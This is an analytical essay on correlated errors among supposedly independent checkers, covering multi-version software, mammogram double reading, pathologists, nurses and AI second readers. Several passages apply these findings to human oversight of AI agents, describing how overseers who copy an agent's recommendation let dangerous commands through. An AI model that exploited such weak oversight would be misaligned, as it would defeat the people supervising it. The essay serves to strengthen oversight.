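In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson tested whether people who work separately make the same mistakes. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine wrote 27 programs from a single specification. Each program had to read simulated radar echoes and decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students were told not to discuss the work, and each program had to pass 200 random tests to count as finished. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on the same million random inputs and compared their answers with those of a program that had already passed several million tests.

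Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right on 99% of inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the 127 or so that their individual failure rates would imply if they had failed independently. On two of those inputs, eight programs failed at once.

The common faults that Knight and Leveson first examined all appeared at both universities, so being taught in the same place does not explain them. Experience did not prevent them either, since the program by the most experienced real-time programmer contained several faults that others had also made. One shared fault was in a test of whether three points lie on a straight line. They do if the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one programmer forgot one of these cases. This fault made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first program also failed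 all 37 times the second did.

*Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990), a later study of the same programs, found that some programmers had made equivalent logical errors. Others had made apparently different errors that still caused failures on the same inputs, because certain unusual inputs cause difficulty in several parts of the problem. Two judges can therefore reason differently and still fail on the same case, so different explanations are weak evidence that their errors are unrelated.

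Knight and Leveson also suggest that testing may remove the faults peculiar to one programmer and leave those that come from common misconceptions. Training and audits could have a similar effect on mammogram readers. If training and audits correct each reader's quirks more easily than errors the whole profession makes, they would lower every reader's miss rate while making the remaining misses more alike.

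Engineers have often cited the experiment as a reason not to pay for several versions of a program. Littlewood and colleagues object that Knight and Leveson's data also show a large benefit from having several versions. Combining three programs by vote was on average about ten times as reliable as using a single program, though some trios were worse than some single programs. The experiment used students and short programs of at most about 1,000 lines, so the tenfold excess of joint failures and the tenfold gain in reliability may not hold elsewhere.

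### A weaker checker with different weaknesses

Eckhardt and Lee's result is pessimistic partly because it assumes that both programs come from the same pool. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (Littlewood and Miller, 1989) lets them come from different pools, such as teams that use different methods. Cases that are hard for one team may then be easy for the other, and the covariance can fall below zero. When it does, the two programs fail together less often than independent programs with the same error rates.

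An invented example shows how much this could help in screening. Suppose half of all cancers appear as masses and half as tiny calcium deposits, and the first reader misses 10% of the masses and 30% of the deposits. The screening program can choose one of three second readers.

| Second reader | Misses masses | Misses deposits | Average miss rate | Joint miss rate if independent | Covariance | Actual joint miss rate |
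|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the first | 10% | 30% | 20% | 4% | +1% | 5% |
| Stronger but similar | 5% | 25% | 15% | 3% | +1% | 4% |
| Weaker but different | 45% | 5% | 25% | 5% | −2% | 3% |

The reader who performs worst alone makes the best partner, because that reader is good at finding the deposits that the first reader misses. An audit that ranked readers by average sensitivity would not identify the best partner.

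A second reader with different weaknesses isn't always the better choice. If the weaker reader missed 95% of masses instead of 45%, the joint miss rate would be 5.5%, worse than with a second reader identical to the first. The example also ignores false alarms, which a weaker reader might raise more often. Littlewood and colleagues point out that adding a very different but much worse method can give worse results than using a good one twice, while two mediocre methods with different weaknesses can do better than the two best. They add that choosing well requires knowing which cases each method fails on, and developers seldom know this. When three methods decide by majority vote, diversity can even make the results worse.

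Negative covariance is easier to construct in theory than to find in practice. Littlewood and Miller found a positive correlation in Knight and Leveson's data and a negative one in another experiment, but Littlewood and colleagues call that second experiment rather contrived. They see no way to justify assuming a negative covariance in a real application. A smaller positive covariance is a more realistic aim, and it still reduces joint misses.

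Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, applied the formula to mammography, studying a computer aid that marks suspicious features on an image so that the reader will examine them. Like a second reader, such an aid can help with two kinds of misses. Some are random lapses, and any second look will catch many of these. Others are systematic, because a given reader or algorithm has trouble with certain cancers every time, and only a judge with different weaknesses will catch them. An aid that was good at finding the cancers that are hardest for readers could be very useful even if it were much worse than readers on most others.

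Strigini and colleagues show how much this matters with figures that they describe as realistic in size but not taken from any product.

| | Easy cancers (90% of cases) | Difficult cancers (10% of cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Aid fails to mark the cancer | 7% | 41% |
| Reader misses a marked cancer | 14% | 40% |
| Reader misses an unmarked cancer | 18% | 90% |

With these figures, the reader and the aid together miss 18.9% of cancers. Nine in ten cancers are easy, but cutting the aid's failures on them by 90% lowers the miss rate only to 18.7%, because readers usually find easy cancers without help. The same improvement on difficult cancers lowers it to 17.1%. Even with a perfect aid, readers would still miss 16.6%, because they dismiss some cancers that the aid has marked.

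These calculations depend on knowing how readers behave when the aid succeeds and when it fails, and that behavior may change as they learn to trust it. The covariance formula also assumes that neither judge's chance of missing a case depends on what the other did. Strigini and colleagues doubt that this holds for readers who can see the aid's marks.

### Joint misses in English screening

Researchers can use screening records to estimate how often two human readers miss the same cancers. In the study by Quinn and colleagues, readers made their decisions separately. The study identified 5,577 women at later screens who were diagnosed with cancer at that screen, before the next one or at the next one.

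| | Second reader flags | Second reader passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reader flags | 2,564 | 211 | 2,775 |
| First reader passes | 338 | 2,464 | 2,802 |
| Total | 2,902 | 2,675 | 5,577 |

The first reader missed 50.2% of these cancers and the second missed 48.0%. Both missed 44.2%, compared with the 24.1% expected if their misses were independent, so the covariance is about 20 percentage points. The second reader flagged 52% of women with cancer, but only 12% (338 of 2,802) of those the first reader had passed. First screens show a similar pattern. Both readers missed 36.0% of 1,279 cancers, compared with 16.9% expected under independence, and the second reader flagged 15% of the cancers the first had missed.

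The 12%, which would make a second reader nearly useless for catching the first reader's misses, may be misleading. Of the 5,577 cancers, 2,117 were found only at the next screen, normally three years later. Many of these may have been invisible at the earlier screen, and some may not have existed yet. Every reader will miss a cancer that doesn't exist yet, so such cases raise the covariance but are not evidence of how people read images.

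To estimate the most this could matter, we can make the extreme assumption that both readers passed all 2,117 of these women, and leave them out.

| | All 5,577 cancers | Without the 2,117 found at the next screen |
|---|---|---|
| First reader missed | 50.2% | 19.8% |
| Second reader missed | 48.0% | 16.1% |
| Both would miss if independent | 24.1% | 3.2% |
| Both missed | 44.2% | 10.0% |
| Share of the first reader's misses that the second flagged | 12% | 49% |

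On this assumption, the second reader flagged 84% of the remaining cancers but only 49% of the ones the first reader had missed. The 49% is a maximum for this group of 3,460, because the share would be lower if either reader had in fact flagged some of the women whose cancers appeared at the next screen. The number of cancers that both readers missed would still be three times the number expected if their errors were independent.

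The remaining cancers include 641 interval cancers, and the NHS programme estimates that most interval cancers showed no sign at the previous screen. Also excluding those that showed no sign could raise the share above 49%. It is unclear by how much, because the published counts do not separate the readers' decisions by when each cancer was found.

Leaving out every cancer that appeared later would instead understate how often both readers miss a cancer. Doctors found 2,819 of the cancers at the screen, after recalling the women for tests. At least one reader must have flagged each of these women, so the joint miss rate among these cancers is zero, however poor the readers are. Studies that count only cancers found at the screen, including the large English comparison in which second readers added 8.9% of detections, can show what a second reader adds but not what both readers miss.

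The same decisions give a joint miss rate of 44%, 10% or zero, depending on which later cancers are counted. The 44% is too high as a measure of what readers overlooked, and the zero is meaningless. Between these extremes, the evidence favours correlated errors. If interval cancers are included, even the assumption that removes as many joint misses as possible leaves a rate of 10.0%, compared with the 3.2% expected if the readers' errors were independent.

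Case difficulty may not account for all of the excess. Some second readers may have seen the first opinion without reporting it. Centres may also differ in equipment or staff skill, which would make both readers at a weaker centre miss more. According to Quinn and colleagues, quality-assurance guidelines recommend pairing inexperienced readers with experienced ones, and readers who recall few women with readers who recall many, though busy units find this hard to arrange. Such pairings balance skill and caution but do not ensure that the two readers have trouble with different cancers.

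False alarms are correlated too. Among 85,008 women who had a first screen and no cancer diagnosis, the first reader flagged 7,517 and the second flagged 6,878. By chance, both would have flagged about 608 of the same women, but they both flagged 4,492. The second reader repeated 60% of the first reader's false alarms, presumably because some harmless features look suspicious to almost everyone. A second reader who agrees with an alarm therefore adds less confirmation than an independent one would.

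A third reader of the same image cannot find a cancer that the image does not show, but a judge with different information might. Littlewood and colleagues describe aircraft that carry several instruments for estimating speed or altitude, each based on a different physical principle. For an AI agent about to delete a folder, the equivalent might be an added reviewer that can check whether a backup exists. A reviewer that sees only the agent's conversation will approve the deletion if nothing in it suggests that the folder is the only copy, and a more capable reviewer with the same conversation may do no better.

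### Reading in opposite orders

Two readers might also miss the same cancers because their attention lapses at the same point. In England, both readers normally work through a batch of mammograms in the same order. In many laboratory tasks, people detect fewer targets the longer they search, an effect psychologists call the *vigilance decrement*. If readers tire in this way, both will be most likely to miss cancers at the end of the batch, which will add to the covariance.

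The CO-OPS trial, which supplied Quinn and colleagues' data, tested a simple remedy. Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues (2016), in *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings*, randomized about 37,700 batches at 46 English centres. The two readers went through the images in opposite orders in half the batches and in the same order in the rest. With opposite orders, one reader would be fresh where the other was tired, and so should have caught more of the other's lapses. That should have produced more disagreements for arbitrators to settle and, if they settled them well, more cancers found.

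| | Opposite orders | Same order |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 596,642 | 597,505 |
| Cancers found | 5,272 (0.88%) | 5,212 (0.87%) |
| Women recalled | 4.14% | 4.17% |
| Readers disagreed | 3.43% | 3.48% |

Changing the order made no detectable difference. Earlier data from eight centres had suggested that it might help readers find one more cancer per 2,000 women, or 0.05 percentage points. The trial's 95% confidence interval runs from −0.02 to 0.04 points, which excludes a gain of that size. The result was the same at the 16 centres whose systems hid the first reader's decision from the second, so the lack of a difference was not due to second readers looking up the first opinion.

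The reason seems to be that there was no decline in detection to offset. A reader's odds of detecting a cancer were almost the same at the fortieth case as at the first (odds ratio 0.987, 95% confidence interval 0.929 to 1.048). Readers wanted to recall 6.4% of women at the start of a batch and 4.6% at the fortieth case, so they raised fewer false alarms without finding fewer cancers. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues therefore suggest that reading in batches of up to 60 is probably beneficial.

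This makes it unlikely that both readers tiring at the same time explains much of the overlap in misses, at least in batches of 40, which take 20 to 30 minutes. The trial did not record breaks, hours or how tired the readers felt. About 13% of the women in the opposite-order group did not have their images read as planned, which would have diluted a real effect. The results also covered only cancers found at screening, so they did not directly count the ones that both readers missed. The trial tested only lapses tied to a position in the batch. Brief lapses that happen to each reader at unrelated times do not add to the covariance, and an ordinary second reading already catches many of them.

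## Does the second reader judge independently once the first opinion is known?

Hard cases lead two readers to the same mistakes even when neither knows what the other decided. If the second reader can see the first opinion and sometimes adopts it, they will share more mistakes still. Suppose the second reader copies the first in a share *c* of cases and judges the rest independently. Leaving differences in difficulty aside,

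joint miss rate = *m*₁ × [*c* + (1 − *c*) × *m*₂].

If two readers each miss 20% of cancers and their errors are independent, both will miss the same cancer 4% of the time. If the second reader copies the first in a quarter of cases, that rate doubles to 8%. Copying also removes a quarter of their disagreements, so those cases never go to arbitration, and in the records they look like cases on which two experts agreed.

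A radiologist who has read a colleague's conclusion tends to reach the same one. Smith called this *alliterative error* in a 1967 monograph on errors in radiology.

### English readers copied recalls but not passes

In *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, Cooper and colleagues looked for alliterative error in the CO-OPS records of 1,119,191 women at 43 English centres. The reporting software hid the first reader's opinion behind the word "Entered" for 34.2% of the women. For the rest, the second reader could see it.

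When the first reader recalled a woman at her first screen, the second reader also recalled her 69.8% of the time if blinded to the first opinion and 74.7% if not. When the first reader passed her, the second reader recalled her 2.33% of the time if blinded and 2.32% if not, so blinding made no difference. These figures come from a statistical model that adjusts for the woman's age and for differences between readers and centres, and the raw counts for all screens show the same pattern.

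| | Second reader blinded | Not blinded |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 382,490 | 736,701 |
| First reader recalls | 5.09% | 5.35% |
| Second reader recalls | 4.73% | 5.18% |
| Second reader disagrees with a recall | 38.6% | 33.0% |
| Recalled after arbitration | 3.96% | 4.16% |
| Cancers found | 0.88% | 0.86% |
| Sensitivity | 82.4% | 82.6% |
| Specificity | 96.9% | 96.7% |

If the two groups were otherwise alike, about one in seven disagreements over a recall disappeared when the second reader could see the first reader's decision. That amounts to roughly 2,200 women whose cases were not sent to arbitration as disagreements, although some centres also arbitrated recalls on which both readers agreed.

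The asymmetry probably arises because first readers pass about 95% of women, so the second reader learns very little from a pass, whereas a recall is rare and means that a colleague saw something. The asymmetry also explains why sensitivity did not fall. Copying a recall cannot cause a miss, and it may even prevent one when an arbitrator would have wrongly cleared a woman with cancer. But it does let false alarms through. Of the women recalled after arbitration, 22.1% had cancer when the second reader was blinded, compared with 20.6% when the second reader was not.

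The effect of blinding on recalls is less certain than the copying. Centres mostly chose either blinded or unblinded reading, and those that blinded may have had more experienced readers. When the second reader was blinded, second readers recalled 0.45 percentage points fewer women, but first readers also recalled 0.26 points fewer, although they decide before there is anything to copy. Cooper and colleagues suggest that first readers may behave differently when they expect a colleague to see their decision, but they accept that the centres themselves may differ.

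Six centres used both systems, and among their 179,573 women the odds of recall were still about 12% lower with blinding. The readers switched blinding on or off themselves, so the comparison was not randomized. It is harder to explain the copying as a general inclination to recall at unblinded centres, because readers with that inclination should also have recalled more of the women whom the first reader had passed.

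### What blinding did in the Netherlands

Cooper and colleagues summarize a Dutch study by Klompenhouwer and colleagues that compared blinded and unblinded reading in a program that recalled every woman either reader flagged. The same team later had a third reader look back at the disagreements and decide which women to recall, to estimate what arbitration would have done.

| | Blinded | Not blinded |
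|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 83.1% | 75.5% |
| Women recalled | 3.3% | 2.9% |
| False alarms | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 screens | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| Sensitivity with projected arbitration | 76.0% | 72.7% |
| Women recalled with projected arbitration | 2.2% | 2.3% |

Without arbitration, blinding was associated with much higher sensitivity and more false alarms. The first reader's flag was already enough for a recall, so a second reader who copied it did not affect who was recalled. Unless the first readers behaved differently, the difference must therefore come from women whom the first reader passed. Dutch second readers who could see a pass seem to have been less willing to contradict it, which is the opposite of the English pattern. This may be because a lone flag sent a woman straight to further tests in the Netherlands, but only sent her images to an arbitrator in England.

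The Dutch detection rates did not differ detectably, so the higher sensitivity depends largely on the interval cancers. With projected arbitration, the sensitivity advantage shrank from 7.6 percentage points to 3.3, which could be due to chance. Blinding therefore appears to add both detections and false alarms when a flag from either reader counts, but mainly to remove false alarms when an arbitrator settles disagreements.

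### A randomized trial with skin biopsies

Neither screening study can fully separate the effect of seeing the first opinion from differences between the groups. *Effect of Prior Diagnoses on Dermatopathologists' Interpretations of Melanocytic Lesions* (2022), a trial led by Joann Elmore, can separate them because it was randomized. Melanocytic lesions are growths of pigment cells, from ordinary moles to melanoma, and dermatopathologists are specialists who diagnose them under the microscope.

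Each of 149 dermatopathologists read 18 biopsies without seeing an earlier opinion. At least a year later, they read the same slides again without being told they were the same. For a random subset of cases, the researchers showed them a real diagnosis by another dermatopathologist, chosen because it was more severe or less severe than the participant's own first reading. For the other cases, the researchers said no earlier diagnosis was available.

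This control condition matters because pathologists often change their diagnosis on a second look at the same slide. Those who saw a more severe diagnosis were 1.52 times as likely to raise the severity of their own diagnosis as those who saw no diagnosis (95% confidence interval 1.34 to 1.73). Those who saw a milder one were 1.38 times as likely to lower it (1.19 to 1.59). For example, if 20 of every 100 diagnoses became more severe when pathologists saw no diagnosis, about 30 would when they saw a more severe one.

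Some pathologists abandoned a correct diagnosis because a colleague had given a wrong one. According to MDedge's *Second opinions on melanocytic lesions swayed when first opinion is known*, a more severe prior diagnosis nearly doubled the chance that pathologists would change a correct reading to a more severe one (relative risk 1.96), compared with a 1.46-fold increase for incorrect readings. This doesn't establish that correct readers were easier to sway, because the confidence intervals overlap, and if pathologists seldom upgrade correct readings without seeing a prior diagnosis, a small absolute increase produces a large ratio.

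The pathologists were poor judges of their own independence. Before the trial, 31% said that earlier diagnoses did not influence them at all. MDedge reports that a milder earlier diagnosis swayed this group about as much as it swayed the other pathologists. A more severe one swayed them somewhat less (1.29, against 1.64 for the others), but the difference could be due to chance.

Kathleen Kerr, the trial's senior author, speculates in the University of Washington's *Pathologists giving second opinions are influenced by knowledge of first diagnosis* that the effect was so large because these biopsies are very hard to diagnose. A first opinion would presumably have less influence when the melanoma is obvious, but Kerr adds that second opinions matter most in hard cases.

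### Equal accuracy, less disagreement

Every earlier diagnosis in the trial contradicted the participant's own. In ordinary practice, many first opinions are right, and leaning towards them will sometimes correct a second reader's mistake. The trial therefore measures how strongly a first opinion influences pathologists, but not whether they do worse on balance when they see one.

Kerr, Longton and colleagues (2022), in *Histopathological diagnosis of cutaneous melanocytic lesions*, compared sets of three independent readings with sets in which the second and third pathologists saw the earlier readings. They used 100 biopsies in five classes of severity. The combined diagnosis was the majority view or, if all three differed, the middle one. They scored this diagnosis against the consensus of three recognized experts.

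| | Blinded | Not blinded |
|---|---|---|
| Combined diagnosis correct | 69.2% | 69.9% |
| All three readers agreed | 49.9% | 59.8% |
| All three agreed, when the combined diagnosis was wrong | 19.0% | 29.9% |

A single pathologist was right 65.3% of the time, and two further opinions improved accuracy modestly. Accuracy was the same whether or not the readers could see each other's diagnoses, presumably because what they learned from earlier opinions made up for the independence they lost.

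The last row of the table shows the loss. Suppose a hospital sends a biopsy for further review whenever the three readers disagree. This rule would flag 81% of the wrong diagnoses if the readers were blinded, but only 70% if they were not. Blinding would also mean reviewing half of all cases instead of 40%. A hospital that compared only the accuracy of the combined diagnoses would conclude that blinding was pointless, and would not notice that disagreement flags fewer errors without it.

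One biopsy in the study was an invasive melanoma of the most serious class. Of its 16 unblinded sets of readings, 7 produced a diagnosis at least two classes too mild, and in 2 of those all three pathologists chose the same wrong class. Unanimous errors are dangerous because they give nobody a reason to look again. Third readers were also more confident when they agreed with both earlier readers, but this doesn't by itself show undue influence, because easy cases would produce both agreement and confidence.

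### Two nurses and one dose

Hospitals have tested a different kind of second opinion at the bedside, where two nurses check a medicine before a patient receives it. In an *independent* check, the second nurse verifies the drug and works out the dose separately. In a *primed* check, the first nurse shares information that may influence the second, for example by reading out the dose and asking the second to confirm it.

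In *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2020), Westbrook and colleagues report on observations of 298 nurses giving 5,140 doses in a children's hospital. Hospital policy required a double check for 3,563 of these doses. The nurses did some form of check almost every time, so an audit of signatures would have found excellent compliance. But only 36 checks (1.0%) were independent, while 3,296 (92.5%) were primed, meaning that the first nurse shared information that could influence the second.

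The required checks had no detectable effect on errors. The odds of an error with a full double check were 0.89 times the odds without one (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.21), so the checks could have a useful benefit or do a small amount of harm. Each check took 6.4 minutes on average, or 107 hours of work per 1,000 doses.

Thirty-six independent checks are far too few to tell whether independent checking would have worked. The odds of an error were 29% lower when a check was optional and nurses chose to do one, which points to something other than independence. Those nurses may have been more careful in general, or may have asked for help because something looked wrong. A colleague asked about a specific doubt may also look harder than one who has to sign off every dose.

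The wider literature does little to settle this question. In *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2019), Koyama and colleagues found 13 studies. Only three reported whether checks were independent or primed, and none measured harm to patients. In one of the better studies, at a Finnish hospital, double-checking was associated with 56% lower odds of an error. In *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn't Dissuade Providers From Using Them*, the Institute for Safe Medication Practices accepts that good studies are scarce but argues that hospitals should keep using independent checks judiciously.

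The most direct evidence for independence comes from a simulation in *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check* (Douglass, Elder and Watson, 2018), which planted a wrong dose and a wrong drug in a case given to 43 pairs of nurses. Double-checking caught the wrong dose only 33% of the time, against 9% for a single check, and the wrong drug 100% of the time, against 54%. Koyama and colleagues note that independent checks caught both errors more often than primed ones. But the nurses who double-checked were giving insulin and the others were giving midazolam, a sedative, so extra care with insulin may explain some of the difference between double and single checks.

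A checker can also look at the right item and still miss the error. *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* describes 29 errors that a double check could still have stopped, all of which reached the simulated patient. In 14 of them, the nurses had checked the step that was wrong and accepted it.

### When each checker relies on the other

Two checkers can lose their independence by copying each other, but each may also take less care because the other is there. Koyama and colleagues cite qualitative studies in which responsibility became diffused between the two nurses, checking became automatic, and junior nurses left a senior colleague's error uncorrected. Observers also saw junior nurses defer in this way in the insulin simulation.

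Suppose a nurse working alone misses 10% of wrong doses. Two equally careful nurses who err independently would both miss 1%. If each relaxes because a colleague will also check, and misses 30%, together they miss 9%, and most of the benefit of the second nurse is lost. If each misses more than about 32%, the pair does worse than one careful nurse.

Blinding does not stop checkers from relying on each other, because they still know that somebody else is checking. Blinding also cannot hide whose work they are checking. Koyama and colleagues point out that a nurse who knows a colleague's experience and qualifications may already have decided how closely to look.

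### What a first opinion is good for

Most dermatopathologists prefer to see the earlier diagnosis. One reason to do so is that the first reader may have noticed a faint abnormality that the second would overlook. Cooper and colleagues did not measure how second readers used the decisions they saw, so some of the extra agreement in England may have come from readers who looked again and found a real abnormality. If so, these second looks did not detectably increase the number of cancers found.

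Clinical information also helps. In *The Influence of Clinical Information in the Histopathologic Diagnosis*, a panel of pathologists agreed completely on 36 of 99 skin lesions from the slides alone and on 51 once they had clinical information. More agreement does not necessarily mean more accuracy, as the unblinded readers showed. But facts about a patient are evidence about the case, so a hospital can share them with the second reader while withholding the first diagnosis, which is a conclusion from evidence the second reader can usually examine directly.

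It can also share the conclusion later. Kerr and colleagues suggest a blinded reading first, followed by a discussion if the two pathologists disagree. Most consultants in the study said they already look at the slides before reading the first opinion, but they read it before finalizing their own. Writing down a provisional diagnosis before reading the first opinion would preserve any disagreement. Only the disputed cases would need time for discussion. In English screening, blinding was associated with only 2 more disagreements per 1,000 women.

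### An agent's recommendation

An AI agent that asks to run a command is recommending that its overseer treat the command as safe. When English mammogram readers copied alarms, some healthy women were recalled unnecessarily, but an overseer who copies the agent's view will let dangerous commands through. The English readers did not copy passes, but this offers limited reassurance because those passes were routine verdicts on mostly ordinary mammograms. An escalated command comes with an explicit opinion about a doubtful case, which is closer to the skin biopsies, where the first opinion swayed experts in both directions. Those experts were reacting to colleagues, however, and people may give a model's advice more weight or less.

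When an overseer copies the agent, it corrects fewer errors and overturns fewer correct decisions. In the earlier example of 100 escalated commands, an independent overseer corrected 15 of the agent's 20 errors and overturned 8 correct decisions, leaving 13 errors. If the overseer instead adopts the agent's view in 40% of cases, regardless of who is right, it corrects 9 errors and overturns about 5 correct decisions, leaving about 16 errors. Complete copying leaves all 20 of the agent's errors. Copying would reduce the harm done by an overseer who is worse than the agent, but there would be no reason to consult such an overseer.

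Developers can apply the pathologists' remedy to at least some escalations. The agent that proposed deleting old branches could show the user the original request, the list of branches and when anyone last used each one, and ask which should go. It would reveal its own selection only after the user answered. This takes more effort than clicking "approve", so it suits rare decisions with serious consequences better than the dozens of prompts a developer may see in a day.

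A high approval rate could mean that the agent is usually right or that the overseer usually goes along with it. To find out which, a developer could borrow the design of Elmore's trial and withhold the agent's recommendation from a random sample of routine prompts. If overseers disagree with the agent far more often when they haven't seen its recommendation, many of their ordinary approvals probably weren't independent judgments.

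## Who settles a disagreement, and what is lost when they do?

A second reader who sees the first opinion can adopt it, but an arbitrator has two contradictory opinions and must reject one. The Dutch program used to recall every woman whom either reader flagged, but since 2015 a third radiologist has read the disputed images, according to *The Impact of Preoperative Breast MRI on Surgical Margin Status*.

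The cost of arbitration in missed cancers follows from a short formula. Write *B* for the share of cancers that both readers flag, *D* for the share that only one flags, and *u* for the chance that the arbitrator upholds a correct flag. Then

final sensitivity = *B* + *D* × *u*.

If two readers each flag 80% of cancers and err independently, both flag 64% of cancers (*B*) and only one flags another 32% (*D*). If an arbitrator upholds three-quarters of the correct lone flags, sensitivity is 88%. If the arbitrator upholds half, it is 80%, the same as either reader alone, and if a quarter, 72%. The break-even point is always one half when the two readers are equally sensitive, because each reader's sensitivity is *B* + *D*/2. Adding a second reader and a sceptical arbitrator can therefore find fewer cancers than using a single reader.

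The same formula applies to false alarms if *u* is replaced by *v*, the chance that the arbitrator upholds a wrong flag. If *u* and *v* are equal, the arbitrator only discards flags at random. Some services also arbitrate recalls that both readers agree on, which shrinks *B* too.

### What human arbitrators dismiss

Martiniussen, Sagstad and colleagues (2022), in *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations*, followed 487,118 Norwegian women for two years after a screen. If either of the two radiologists saw anything suspicious, they discussed the images and decided together, calling in a third if they could not agree.

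Of these women, 35,818 were each flagged by only one radiologist. The consensus meetings recalled 8,810 of them, and tests found cancer in 697. The meetings dismissed the other 27,008, of whom 340 were diagnosed with cancer within two years. On these counts *u* is 67% and *v* is about 23%, so the meetings separated cancers from false alarms fairly well.

Overall accuracy is as misleading for arbitration as it is for screening as a whole. The meetings judged roughly 76% of the disputed women correctly, while an arbitrator who cleared everyone would have judged 97% correctly. An arbitrator's record on ordinary mammograms is also a poor guide to how well they settle disputes, because most of those mammograms are easy and never reach arbitration.

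The 67% is uncertain because Martiniussen and colleagues did not check whether each later cancer appeared where the radiologist had seen something. They cite an earlier Norwegian review of interval cancers in women whom the program had recalled and then cleared. The cancer was the same finding that had prompted the recall in only 43% of those cases. If that share also held for the 340 dismissed women, *u* would be about 83%. But not every woman came back for the next screen, so some dismissed cancers may be missing from the count.

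Women whom the meetings dismissed still had a higher risk of cancer than women whom both radiologists had passed. The meetings dismissed 30,242 women, including some whom both radiologists had flagged. Their odds of an interval cancer were 2.4 times those of women whom both radiologists had passed, and their odds of a cancer at the next screen were 2.8 times as high. They accounted for 117 of the 911 interval cancers. Of those 117, 113 were invasive, and 42% of those with a recorded lymph node result had spread to the nodes, so few were harmless.

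*Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* reports a similar pattern in Switzerland. Radiologists had discussed 26.1% of interval cancer cases at a consensus conference after the previous screen, compared with about 10% of all cases. They had sent roughly half of these women for further tests, which found no cancer. So even when radiologists uphold a correct flag, the follow-up tests can miss the cancer.

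Most audits of arbitration count only the women whom arbitrators recalled, so they cannot measure *u*. *Cancers detected from Consensus Arbitration* (Robinson and Johnston, 2024) reports that meetings at a unit in Northern Ireland recalled 312 of 815 women in disputed cases (38%) and found 40 cancers (13% of those recalled). *Arbitration cancers* (Garnett, 2011) covers 5,635 arbitrations in Coventry, where third readers recalled 27% of the women, and 8.4% of those recalled had cancer. A stricter arbitrator normally recalls fewer women and finds cancer in a larger share of them, but the Northern Irish meetings both recalled a larger share of women and found cancer in a larger share of those recalled. Differences in the women or the first readers could explain that, and neither audit shows how many cancers the arbitrators dismissed. By contrast, *Does arbitration work?* (Williams, Deane and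 colleagues, 2021) reports that of 829 women whom arbitrators in Shrewsbury and Telford had returned to routine screening, 11 had a cancer in the same breast at the next screen.

Martiniussen and colleagues suggest inviting dismissed women back after one year instead of two. At best, that would mean about 80 extra mammograms for each cancer.

### An AI system as the second reader

An AI system can flag cancers that neither human reader would, but in a double-reading program a human arbitrator still decides what to do about them. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, using the mammograms of 45,602 women from two London centres. Several of the researchers work for Google, which built the AI system.

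The study had two arms. The human arm used the first and second readers' original decisions, while the AI arm kept the first reader and replaced the second with Google's system. Then 22 accredited readers, working in pairs, arbitrated 8,732 cases from the two arms. They looked at the current images and any earlier ones before seeing the readers' opinions and, in the AI arm, the boxes the system had drawn around suspicious areas. One centre arbitrated only disagreements, and the other arbitrated every recall. The arbitrators' decisions did not affect anyone's care.

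Warren and colleagues counted every cancer diagnosed within 39 months, including interval cancers and those found at the next screen, which is why sensitivity looks low.

| | Human arm, before arbitration | Human arm, after | AI arm, before arbitration | AI arm, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at the original screen (352) | 100% | 92.6% | 99.1% | 92.3% |
| Interval cancers (136) | 15.4% | 5.9% | 32.4% | 8.8% |
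| Next-round cancers (235) | 12.8% | 5.5% | 34.0% | 8.1% |
| All cancers (723) | 55.7% | 48.0% | 65.4% | 49.2% |
| Specificity | 91.3% | 96.5% | 88.2% | 96.8% |

Before arbitration, the AI arm had flagged about 473 cancers and the human arm 403, a 17% advantage. After arbitration, the totals were 356 and 347. The remaining 3% advantage could be due to chance, so arbitration removed nearly all the benefit of the more sensitive reader.

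A forecast that left out arbitration would have been far too optimistic. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) tested the same system on records from five services, including these two. They estimated that using it as the second reader would raise cancer detection by 17.7% to 20.2%. They could count only the cancers that the readers would pass on to arbitration or further tests, and left the arbitrators' behaviour to Warren's study.

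Services employ arbitrators to reduce unnecessary recalls, and in the AI arm they cut the number of healthy women facing recall from about 5,300 to about 1,440. They also dismissed 117 women who had cancer. Specificity was lower in the AI arm than in the human arm before arbitration and slightly higher afterwards.

Arbitrators also had more work in the AI arm, with 5,283 arbitrations compared with 3,449 in the human arm, an increase of 53%. The increase was 142% at the centre that arbitrated only disagreements and 22% at the centre that already arbitrated every recall. Total reading time still fell because the AI system replaced a human reading of every mammogram. The estimated reduction was 40%, assuming that an arbitration takes five times as long as an ordinary reading.

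Whether a cancer is detected can depend on who arbitrates, even when both opinions come from humans. All 352 cancers in the first row of the table had led to a recall in real life, which is how doctors found them. When new arbitrators in the human arm reviewed the same women with the same two opinions, they dismissed 26 of these cancers. They worked from transcribed notes, some of which did not show where the original reader had seen something, so a live service might miss fewer.

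### The 93 cancers that arbitrators overruled

Of the 117 women with cancer whom arbitrators dismissed in the AI arm, the AI system had flagged 93. Doctors found 13 of these 93 cancers at the original screen, 28 surfaced as interval cancers and 52 appeared at the next screen. In Google's own account of the research, *Improving breast cancer screening workflows with machine learning*, Xi and Golden (2026) say the arbitrators "mistakenly overruled" the system's correct decisions.

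That description is only partly fair. Warren and colleagues could check the location of the cancer in 84 of the 93 women.

| What the AI system had marked | Women |
|---|---|
| The cancer and nothing else | 24 |
| The cancer and other areas | 20 |
| One of the woman's cancers but not another | 4 |
| Only the wrong place | 36 |

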